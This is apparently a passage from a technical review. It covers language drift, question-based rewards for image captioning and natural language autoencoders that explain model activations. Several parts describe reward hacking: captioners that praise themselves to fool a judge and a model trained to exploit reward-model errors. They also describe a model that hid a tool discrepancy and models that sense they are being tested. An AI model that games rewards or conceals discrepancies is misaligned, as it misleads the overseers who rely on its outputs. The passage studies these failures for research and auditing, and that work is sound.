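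The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", with the last word repeated several times, and the receiver still produced an acceptable German sentence. One sender wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". To an English reader this is a false report, although the receiver correctly translated it as "kind", the German for "child".

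This gradual loss of ordinary wording or meaning is called language drift. Much of the improvement did not depend on this drift. When Lee and colleagues left the sender unchanged and trained only the receiver, the German score still rose to 22.37, achieving about three quarters of the full gain.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) reports drift even when every sentence was fluent and true. The reporter described one of two similar cartoon scenes for a listener to pick out. In one version, it could only choose among captions that people had written for the right scene. When training changed only how the reporter chose captions, the co-trained listener picked the right scene 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When training also changed how both networks processed images, the co-trained listener's success rose to 96% and the humans'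 fell to 88%.

In one case the reporter chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the listener trained alongside the reporter picked the right one. The two networks had attached some extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image. Checking each sentence against the facts would not reveal this kind of drift in meaning.

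More recent evidence comes from the reasoning text that language models write before an answer. The same network writes the text and uses it, so the reporter and the listener change together. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. They compared these models with copies that had learned to imitate written solutions. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they gave parts of it to other language models, which had to guess the answer without seeing the question.

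For two of the three models, reinforcement learning produced less readable reasoning than imitation did. Identical copies of a model trained on the same problems were also worse at using each other's reasoning, so the runs had drifted in different directions. The third model barely drifted by comparison. About two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its first answer, so it had little need for new methods. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Sullivan and Koller used a single dataset.

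The paper also proves that a reward for final answers sets no upper limit on drift, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest achievable reward. The second theorem is weaker than it sounds because the measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model can "drift" by becoming more certain of correct answers even if its reasoning stays the same. The theorem also doesn't establish how much a given limit lowers the reward, and the paper doesn't test this experimentally.

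### Does freezing the listener help?

A frozen listener cannot learn a private code with the reporter. Lazaridou and colleagues compared the two arrangements by testing the trained reporters with people. Their frozen listener had learned from human captions that distinguished the target from other scenes. The table shows the share of difficult pairs for which the listener picked the right scene.

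| Reporter | Trained with a co-trained listener: success with that listener | Trained with a co-trained listener: success with people | Trained with a frozen listener: success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from scratch | 98% | 50% | not tested |
| Caption model, then task reward with a penalty for drift | 79% | 69% | 75% |
| Captioning and task reward together | 94% | 71% | 68% |
| Selects among generated captions (product of experts) | 92% | 81% | 86% |
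| Selects among generated captions (noisy channel) | 83% | 86% | 87% |

The reporter trained from scratch succeeded almost every time with its partner, but people using its reports did no better than guessing. Freezing the listener improved human success by 5 or 6 points for two reporters and made little difference for the other two. With about 400 human judgements per reporter, even the 5- or 6-point gains are close to what chance could produce.

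A caption model trained without a task reward scored 78% with human listeners, higher than some reporters trained with a frozen listener. The best reporters chose among 20 captions from an unchanged caption model. Like BLINDER in NetHack, they could learn to select text without getting worse at writing it.

Freezing the listener also doesn't prevent the false report in the mug example. That listener was frozen from the start, and the reporter still learned to call lukewarm coffee cold because of the listener's fixed habits.

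### Staying close to ordinary language

Dasgupta and colleagues suggested starting from a pre-trained reporter and then adjusting it with reinforcement learning. To keep it from moving too far from its starting point, engineers often subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid o)\big).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new probabilities differ from the original ones. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each report its original probability times $e^{\bar R/\beta}$, where $\bar R$ is the report's average reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

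Suppose the original model calls lukewarm mugs "lukewarm" 90% of the time and "cold" 10% of the time. Training with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$ raises the share of "cold" to 16%, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 96%. The penalty does not remove the incentive to make the false report, so how well it prevents false reports depends on its weight and on how accurate the original model was.

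The original model's input matters, because a language model without the picture can only judge whether a sentence is ordinary English. Lee and colleagues added a reward for text that such a model found probable, and the English score recovered from 12.38 to 21.63. Adding a reward for text that matched the image raised it to 23.65 and also improved the German score. The image reward without the language model raised the English score only to 14.20. With both rewards and a language model trained on image captions, the English score reached 26.24, close to the original 27.18. The researchers found no case like "punk" for "child" when they used both rewards, but this method needs a scorer with access to the image.

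Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried a method that does not require images. They repeatedly copied the sender, trained the copy on the task, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's messages, limiting the number of steps in both stages. Short periods of imitation should pass on regular patterns more easily than odd ones. In the same translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. The new method raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score at about its original level.

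When the researchers stopped the imitation after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English score began to fall sharply while the German continued to improve, so the incentive to drift had been present throughout. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported that the method also made human-written text less probable under the trained model. Mixing human examples into joint training instead led to a collapse late in training. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

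### Varying the listeners and the tasks

A private code is less useful to a reporter that has to work with many listeners. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) trained agents to ask and answer questions about an image that only the answerer could see. They paired one questioner with several answerers, or one answerer with several questioners. Human judges found the resulting dialogues more relevant and coherent than those of a single pair, and the agents did no worse at the task.

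Kondylidis and colleagues found that shared interpretations emerged reliably when at least three agents all interacted with one another. But adding listeners doesn't always help. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) compared groups of 1, 2 and 10 listeners, replacing listeners during training in some conditions. Codes from the group of 10 were harder to teach to a new listener than codes from the group of 2, and repeatedly replacing a single listener worked better than using either group. The agents developed these codes from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how a large group would affect a reporter that already uses English.

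Even in a population, agents can succeed with little agreement about the code. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents that both sent and received messages succeeded 98.6% of the time but scored only 68.4% on a measure of shared convention. A moderate amount of imitation raised the convention score to 82.7% and lowered success to 97.4%. The strongest imitation tested raised the convention score to 87.3% but lowered success to 89.3%. A code shared among the agents will not match English unless some of the listeners already understand English and keep its meanings.

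Varying the tasks is a more direct remedy for the problem in the mug example. Suppose that in some episodes the listener has to choose between short and long heating instead of deciding whether to reheat. Short heating is right for a lukewarm mug, and the listener chooses it 90% of the time after "lukewarm" and 10% of the time after "cold". If half the episodes are of this kind, "lukewarm" earns an average reward of 0.65 and "cold" earns 0.525, so the reward favours the true report. With these numbers, the new task has to make up at least 41% of the episodes for the true report to earn more.

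This works only if the reporter does not know the listener's task. A reporter that receives the task description can output "cold" when the listener is deciding whether to reheat the coffee, and "lukewarm" for the same coffee when the listener is deciding how long to reheat it.

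## Can answered questions replace a correct description?

If a reporter isn't told what its listener will have to decide, it must include whatever might matter. Multiple-choice questions are an easy way to create this situation, because one picture can supply many of them. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used such questions to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to describe images. The model receives an image and an instruction to describe it, but not the questions. A frozen, text-only language model then answers the questions from the description alone, and the reward is the share it answers correctly.

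### From answers to an update

If the question is "What color is the frisbee?" and the caption mentions a red frisbee, the listener can pick "red". If the caption leaves the frisbee out, the listener has to guess. For a caption $m$, the reward is

$$R(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{a}_k(m) = y_k\big].$$

The system draws $N$ questions at random from those written for the image. The listener answers the $k$-th question with $\hat{a}_k(m)$, the answer marked correct is $y_k$, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

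The options appear in a new random order each time because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list. With only one draw per caption, a good caption could lose reward because the right answer landed in a position the model tends not to pick. Models trained with one draw averaged 47.3 on five standard benchmarks, and those trained with four averaged 48.4. Eight draws brought no further gain.

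The update method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The reporter writes several captions for the same image, and GRPO compares their rewards with one another. In its usual form, the $i$-th caption has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes captions with a positive advantage more probable and captions with a negative one less probable. Suppose four captions lead to 1, 2, 2 and 3 correct answers out of four. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The grid-room reporter needed a learned prediction of the reward as its baseline, and here the group average serves instead. If all the captions earn the same reward, the reporter learns nothing about the image from that group. Xing and colleagues also penalise the model for moving too far from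 its starting point.

### Where the correct answers come from

This training used no reference captions. Instead, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model 24 times the size of the reporter, wrote five questions about each image and answered them. The method therefore doesn't need correct descriptions, but it does need answers that we are willing to treat as correct.

Some questions give their answers away. A listener can guess the colour of a ripe banana without a caption, so every caption would earn the reward. To remove such questions, a smaller vision-language model $V$ answered each one with and without the image $I$. In the idealised version of the filter, a question $q$ with the answer $a$ stays only if

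$$V(q, I) = a \quad \text{and} \quad V(q) \neq a.$$

$V$ answered each question four times in each condition, with the options shuffled, and only questions that met a threshold were kept. This left about 75,000 images. A model trained on the rejected questions scored 1.1 points lower on average than one trained on the questions that were kept.

The filter also checks the answers, but not independently, since both models belong to the same family. As with GPT-4o's practice conversations in *Be My Eyes*, a shared misreading of a chart passes as correct. The reward then favors a caption with the wrong number over one with the right number.

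$V$ was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that the reporter started from, so the reporter could already have answered nearly every question that passed if asked directly. Training seems mainly to teach it to write such facts down without being asked. This would explain why very few questions are enough. With 20,000 images and one question for each, the average on five benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 48.0, and two or three questions per image raised it only to 48.5. The reporter cannot predict which detail the question will be about, so even one question per image rewards thoroughness in general.

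### The comparison with judges

Xing and colleagues compared this reward with a more obvious one, in which a vision-language model looks at the image and rates the caption. The table gives the average score over eleven benchmarks when a text-only model answers the questions from the captions.

| Model writing the captions | Reward in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | none | 39.9 |
| 3B | rating by UnifiedReward | 38.4 |
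| 3B | rating by Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 |
| 3B | answered questions (CapRL) | 48.3 |
| 72B | none | 48.3 |

UnifiedReward, a model built to rate images and texts, was trained on many short captions that mention only the main objects. It rated short captions higher, and the reporter's captions shrank until it produced only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B rated long captions higher. The reporter trained on its ratings wrote long passages that had little to do with the image, including repeated assurances that the caption was of high quality. Both rating models received the image, so lack of access to the facts did not cause these failures.

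Xing and colleagues conclude that ratings by such judges are fundamentally unreliable, but their experiment does not support so strong a claim. Both judges had about 3 billion parameters, while the model that wrote the questions had 72 billion. Part of CapRL's advantage may come from the larger model's knowledge rather than the form of the reward. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and tried a newer judge with 4 billion parameters. Training on this judge's ratings did not ruin the captions and raised the average from 41.2 to 44.7, compared with 47.5 for training on questions.

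It is also doubtful that the trained 3B model perceives images as well as the 72B model, even though their scores are equal. The test closely resembles the 3B model's training reward and even uses a fine-tuned version of the same listener. The 72B model was not trained to write captions for such a listener, yet it still scored higher on some of the harder benchmarks, such as MathVerse (39.9 against 36.4). The 3B model improved most on questions about infographics, from 40.2 to 64.8, but a caption can help a great deal there simply by copying out all the numbers.

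A less circular test used the captions to train new vision-language models, which were then given images and asked questions about them. A model trained with CapRL's captions averaged 59.9 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for a model trained on the same images with an existing dataset's captions. So the captions' usefulness was not limited to a single text-only model. But the test did not measure how many of the captions' statements were false.

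### Claims that no question covers

Suppose a photo shows a kitchen counter, and the four questions about it are about the colour of the mug, the number of spoons, the word on the tin and the object to the right of the tin. One caption reads: "A green mug and two spoons are on the counter. A tin labelled TEA is to the left of the kettle." A second caption repeats these two sentences and adds five false details: "A cat is asleep on the windowsill. The clock shows ten past three. The mug has a chipped rim, a red cloth hangs from the oven, and a newspaper lies by the sink."

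| Caption | Claims | True claims | Questions answered correctly | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Second | 9 | 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The listener gives the same four answers in both cases, so GRPO does not favor the first caption. More questions would help only to a limited extent, because a question writer who looks at the photo will ask about things in it and has no reason to ask about a cat that is not there.

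Even a detail that a question does cover can attract false claims. Assume four options, a listener that follows the caption when it mentions the detail, and a random guess when it doesn't. If the caption omits the detail, the listener is right 25% of the time. If the reporter states a guess that is correct with probability $g$, the listener is right with probability $g$. When a share $\rho$ of the sampled questions concerns this detail, stating the guess changes the expected reward by

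$$\rho\left(g - \tfrac{1}{4}\right).$$

So the reward favours any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right. A reporter that states every detail it is 40% sure of will increase its reward, although 60% of these statements will be false. For details that no question covers, $\rho$ is zero and accuracy makes no difference to the reward.

The training curves in *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. Late in training, the question reward kept rising while caption correctness fell markedly. On a test that splits captions into single claims and has a model check them against the image, CapRL's trained model scored 66.91, slightly below the 67.77 of the model it started from.

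Yang and colleagues, by contrast, report a slight rise in factuality on a different caption test. After training, their 3B model's factuality rose from 79.3 to 80.5, and its coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. Neither change in accuracy is large, and the difference between the tests may explain the disagreement. But the number of errors can grow even when the percentage is stable. If a caption grew from 40 claims to 80 while its factuality rose from 79.3% to 80.5%, the number of false claims would rise from about 8 to about 16.

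The drawback is clearer in the video results. On Dream-1K, a benchmark of video descriptions, the share of reference details that the captions included rose from 33.4% to 45.4%, but the share of the captions' claims that the benchmark's judge accepted fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute some of this decline to correct details missing from the reference descriptions, and some to small errors and occasional inventions in longer captions.

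### Limits on length and checks on claims

CapRL++ adds a reward for keeping captions short to the question reward. A caption of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) gets the full length reward, a caption of more than 3,072 gets none, and the reward falls linearly between those lengths. Without this term, the model kept adding text to cover more possible questions, and more than 30% of its outputs were cut off at the length limit. With it, the captions became shorter and did about as well on several video benchmarks.

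This keeps captions from growing ever longer but does little to prevent false claims. The second kitchen caption has fewer than 100 tokens, so it earns the full length reward. CapRL++ also adds a reward for video captions whose timestamps are well formed and in chronological order, but invented timestamps can meet both conditions. Only the questions test whether the times are correct, for example by asking when a man first opens a blue door.

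Tang and colleagues address false claims directly. They define completeness as the share of the facts in the image that the caption contains, and correctness as the share of the caption's claims that are true of the image. Nobody has a full list of the facts in an image, so they approximate both quantities. For completeness they use questions, as in CapRL, but four different vision-language models write them, and a procedure discards questions that add little variety. The resulting dataset has about 44,000 images with an average of ten questions each. For correctness, a model splits the caption into single claims, up to a maximum of five, and a vision-language model with access to the image gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. The total is

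$$R = \alpha R_{\text{comp}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{corr}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$, so correctness has 95% of the weight. If the checker were always right and examined every claim, the first kitchen caption would earn 1 and the second $0.05 + 0.95 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 0.47$.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with each reward alone and with both together. In the table, "answers" is the score for questions answered from the captions, and "claims" is the score from checking single claims. ChartQA tests how well a model reads charts, and OCRBench tests how well it reads text in images.

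| Reward | ChartQA: answers | ChartQA: claims | OCRBench: answers | OCRBench: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

Training with only the correctness reward improved the claims but lowered the score for answers on OCRBench by almost 10 points. A reporter can avoid errors by leaving out whatever is hard to read, so a correctness reward needs to be paired with something that discourages omissions. Training with only the completeness reward did not always reduce correctness, since the claims about charts became slightly more accurate.

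Across nine benchmarks, the model's score on the check of claims rose from 70.19 to 70.57 after training with both rewards, a gain small enough that another training run might not reproduce it. Its score on answers rose more, from 50.05 to 52.80. In one example with eight geometric objects, the untrained model counted nine, CapRL's model described seven, and the model trained with both rewards got the number right.

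Because correctness is the share of claims that are true, a reporter can also raise it by adding safe statements. If the second kitchen caption added eleven statements like "the counter has a surface", its correctness would rise from 44% to 75%, even though it would still contain all five invented claims.

### Comparing a caption with another caption

People can supply the missing facts, but this takes work. For *SC-Captioner*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe 6,500 images, then had human experts remove the errors and add missing details. Their model writes a caption and then revises it. The reward compares the objects, attributes and relations that the revision added or removed with those in the corrected reference. This reward can penalise a true detail that the reference omits, though Zhang and colleagues rarely saw this when the references were fairly complete. They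 also note that questions used to evaluate captions cover only a small part of the content.

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference that may itself be wrong. It calls the reference a "witness" and the image an "adjudicator". A frozen vision-language model receives the image, the reference and the new caption, and looks for omissions and contradictions. If the reference mentions one spoon and the caption two, the model is supposed to check the image to decide which is right. It then scores the caption for correctness, completeness and text quality. The text-quality score penalises captions that praise themselves, the trick that worked on one of the judges in CapRL.

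Lu and colleagues calculate how likely such a comparison is to expose false claims. Suppose an image contains $K$ facts, the reference states $r$ of them, and the caption makes $e$ false claims, each of which conflicts with a different fact. If all facts are equally likely to be involved, every false claim escapes detection with probability

$$\prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{K-r-j}{K-j}.$$

With 50 facts and five false claims, this is 31% for a reference that states 10 facts and 7% for one that states 20. On these assumptions, even a short reference pushes the reporter in the right direction, though more weakly than a long one.

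The false claim that a cat is on the windowsill does not fit the assumptions. A reference caption is unlikely to mention that the windowsill is empty, so nothing in it would contradict the claim. Facts are not equally likely to be mentioned either. References tend to cover conspicuous things, which leaves the reporter freer to invent small details in the background.

Even so, the reported gains are larger than CCCaption's. An 8-billion-parameter model's factuality score on CapMAS, a benchmark for detailed captions, rose from 76.25 to 81.48. The score reached 86.42 after a second round, in which the trained model wrote the references and a fresh copy trained on them. CapRL's model scored 63.76 on this test, but it started from a smaller, older model, so the gap does not measure the difference between the rewards.

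The researchers also repeated the first round with parts of the reward removed. Without the reference, factuality was 76.27, no better than before training. Without the image, it was 81.37, almost the same as with the full reward. Removing the image hurt other measures more, but the adjudicator apparently contributed little to factuality. Most of the gain in factuality came from comparing one text with another, and the first set of references came from an existing captioning model that had seen the images.

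Five models each captioned 500 images. A model then compared the five captions of each image and selected claims for human annotators to check. The annotators confirmed 494 false claims in VCap's captions and 996 in GPT-5.4's, although VCap's captions were about four times as long. Because of how the claims were selected, an invented detail that no other caption contradicted could go unnoticed here too. The VCap reward agreed with the human ranking of two captions in 61.1% of cases. Random choice would agree in 50% of cases or somewhat more, since ties counted as agreement.

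### How well does the checker have to see?

A checker does not need to be better than the reporter at writing captions. CCCaption used Qwen3-VL-2B both to score the claims and as the reporter's starting point. Judging whether a mug is green may be easier than deciding what to say about a whole kitchen, and a model can focus on that single claim when it judges.

Suppose the checker gives true claims an average score of $h$ and false ones an average score of $f$. A claim that is true with probability $g$ then has an expected score of

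$$g h + (1-g) f.$$

Since the correctness reward is an average over claims, adding this claim raises the reward only if its expected score is above the caption's current average. With $h = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, a claim that is equally likely to be true or false has an expected score of 0.6, so adding it lowers the reward of a caption whose other claims are all true. Although the checker in this example is far from perfect, it still trains the reporter to leave out doubtful claims.

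However, $h$ must exceed $f$ for each kind of claim. A checker that cannot read clocks will give the wrong answer "ten past three" and the correct time the same score on average, so training will not reward the reporter for getting the time right. If the checker is systematically wrong about some kind of detail, $f$ exceeds $h$ and training rewards the error. This danger is greatest when the reporter and the checker are copies of one model, because they are likely to misread the same things.

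Even a model that reads images perfectly has to infer the coffee's temperature from the steam. If it writes a question about whether the coffee is hot, the reward will train the reporter to state the inference as a fact.

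## Can a report be scored by rebuilding what was observed?

A question-answering reward needs questions with answers that someone accepts as correct. Nobody can write such questions about a language model's internal state. As the model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each list has 3,584 numbers. Later layers use them to predict the next token, but nobody can read off what they represent, so there are no correct descriptions for a reporter to imitate and no correct answers to score it against.

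The scorer does, however, have the full activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses it to compute a reconstruction reward. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild it from the English alone. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a code. Here the code is a text of fewer than 500 tokens.

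### Two models and one loss

Both models start as copies of the language model under study, which stays unchanged. The reporter, which the paper calls the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one token's embedding (the list of numbers that normally represents a word). The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the report, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last activation into the reconstruction.

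Write $h$ for the original activation, scaled to length 1, $m$ for the report, and $g_\psi(m)$ for the reconstruction, where $\psi$ stands for the reconstructor's parameters. Training minimises the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\,\|h-g_\psi(m)\|^2\,\big].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It takes the sampled reports as inputs and the original activations as targets, and moves $\psi$ against the gradient $\nabla_\psi\|h-g_\psi(m)\|^2$. The reporter's parameters affect the loss only through which words it samples, so it needs reinforcement learning, with the reward

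$$R(h,m) = -\|h-g_\psi(m)\|^2.$$

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO on groups of reports about the same activation. Each training step updates both the reporter and the reconstructor, which serves as the listener.

In an invented example, the activation has two entries, $h = (0.6, 0.8)$. The reconstructor outputs $(0.8, 0.6)$ from one report and $(1, 0)$ from another. The squared distances are 0.08 and 0.80, so the rewards are −0.08 and −0.80, and GRPO makes the first report more probable. If the regression step acted directly on the output, a learning rate of 0.1 would move $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.76, 0.64)$ and reduce the error from 0.08 to about 0.05.

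The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always outputting the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Let the example contain one more activation, $(0.6, -0.8)$, which the reconstructor rebuilds as $(0, -1)$ with an error of 0.40. The average error, counting the first report above, is 0.24. The average activation is $(0.6, 0)$, at a squared distance of 0.64 from each of the two, so the FVE is $1 - 0.24/0.64 \approx 0.63$.

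Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

### Why plain copies failed

Training from plain copies was unstable. The reporter had never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Like the pairs in signalling games, the two models could succeed with any code they shared, including one that no person could read.

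The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each one by describing what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. The reporter learned to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of reinforcement learning steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

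The summaries gave the reporter readable English, a format and a first link between activations and words. But Claude wrote them from the text alone, so the reporter first learned what activations represent from another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty like the one in the work on language drift discouraged text that was improbable under the initial supervised model, including unreadable codes. The penalty doesn't measure accuracy, because an invented quotation in fluent English can be as probable under that model as a real one. It also didn't fully preserve writing quality, which declined steadily over training.

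The researchers looked for a private code by paraphrasing the reports, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. The reconstructor therefore relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Evidence that the reports are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reports on three Claude models in five settings where they could work out in advance what an activation should contain. Scores generally rose as the FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test for the reports on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that training improved the reports, but not that the reports contained anything a reader of the text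 would miss.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted the activations of single words to create activations that no text had produced. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". Across four open models, the reports on these combined activations named the expected word 80–87% of the time and almost never the subtracted one. When the activation of the third word ("woman" in the example) never led to the expected word by itself, the combination still did 77–82% of the time. This is good evidence that the reporter responds to the activations it receives, at least for single words.

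Other evidence comes from editing a report and using the result to change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The report on the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line did end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the report. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference $\Delta$ between its outputs to the model's activation:

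$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited report contained the word "mouse", the intervention might have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment is less open to this objection because its edit did not introduce any number for the model to repeat. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always answered with an even number. Changing mentions of reward to penalty in the report, and steering with the difference, produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector.

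The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because invented documents in its training data claimed that reward models prefer this. A second language model had to discover the motive behind such habits. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the second model succeeded 12–15% of the time when it had the reports but not the training data. Without the reports, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the audited model.

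But the reporter in this audit started as a copy of the target, so its parameters had already been trained on the invented documents. When a report named the fictitious study in those documents, the name could have come from the reporter's parameters instead of the activation. The activation mattered at least somewhat, because reporters that started with the same parameters but were trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

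### Invented details

The report on the couplet also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To measure such inventions, called confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the reports on Opus 4.6 into single claims and compare each claim with the text. Haiku accepted about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one report gave the correct subject but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstructions improved.

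Claims that recurred in the reports on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation before they rely on a finding. Recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement between separate reporters, because the same reporter writes every report and may make the same mistake each time.

The reward slightly favours true claims. Deleting a single true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both trends were noisy. A false claim about a Korean king can still help the reconstructor because it suggests that the text is about Korean history.

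*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises an experiment by other researchers which shows that reconstruction may require little truth. They trained two pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, and deliberately used implausible summaries in the initial supervised training of one. After reinforcement learning, this pair reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary pair. A language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary pair, whose figure had been 21% before reinforcement learning. The implausible summaries still usually quoted the end of the passage correctly, which may account for much of the successful reconstruction.

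### Identifying an activation and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that such results follow from the objective. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards a report only for how closely the reconstructor returns to the original activation.
2. To do this, the report has to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to state correctly what the activation does in the model.
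3. A report can therefore earn a high reward while making a false claim about what the activation does.
4. Such a claim needs an independent test, for instance changing the activation and observing whether the model's output changes as the claim predicts.
5. For hidden objectives and deliberate deception in a deployed model, the facts needed for such a test are missing.

They conclude that a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that an explanation is correct. The first step follows from the loss. They illustrate the next two with an imagined report that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to locate the activation. If so, the part about softening bad news could be missing or false without much effect on the score.

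Šekrst and Geld give the example of replacing a true claim with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. This would probably reduce the reward somewhat, since a reconstructor that has learned English should respond to the change of subject. Their objection is stronger when the true and false claims are similar. For example, "softening bad news" and "concealing bad news" differ by one word, but an auditor would react to them very differently.

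In one such case from the original research, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out a sum as 491, received 492 from a deliberately faulty tool, and answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The reports on its answer contained references to deception. Because these appeared only at the answer and not before it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took them as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The wording of the reports alone would not have settled the matter, but a separate method of tracing influences inside the model confirmed that its earlier answer had outweighed the tool's.

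The original paper already accepts much of this argument, since it describes the reports as a source of hypotheses and checks its case studies by other methods. It also tries to make up for the missing ground truth on one important question, whether a model represents that it is being tested. The researchers compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from representing a test, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The share of conversations whose reports mentioned a test generally changed as expected. Anthropic gives this share as 16% for a test of destructive behaviour in coding, where the model's output never mentioned being tested, and less than 1% for real conversations.

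Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between the conditions. But they point out that a state representing an artificial-looking prompt would respond to the same changes, so the experiments don't establish that the state is a belief about being tested.

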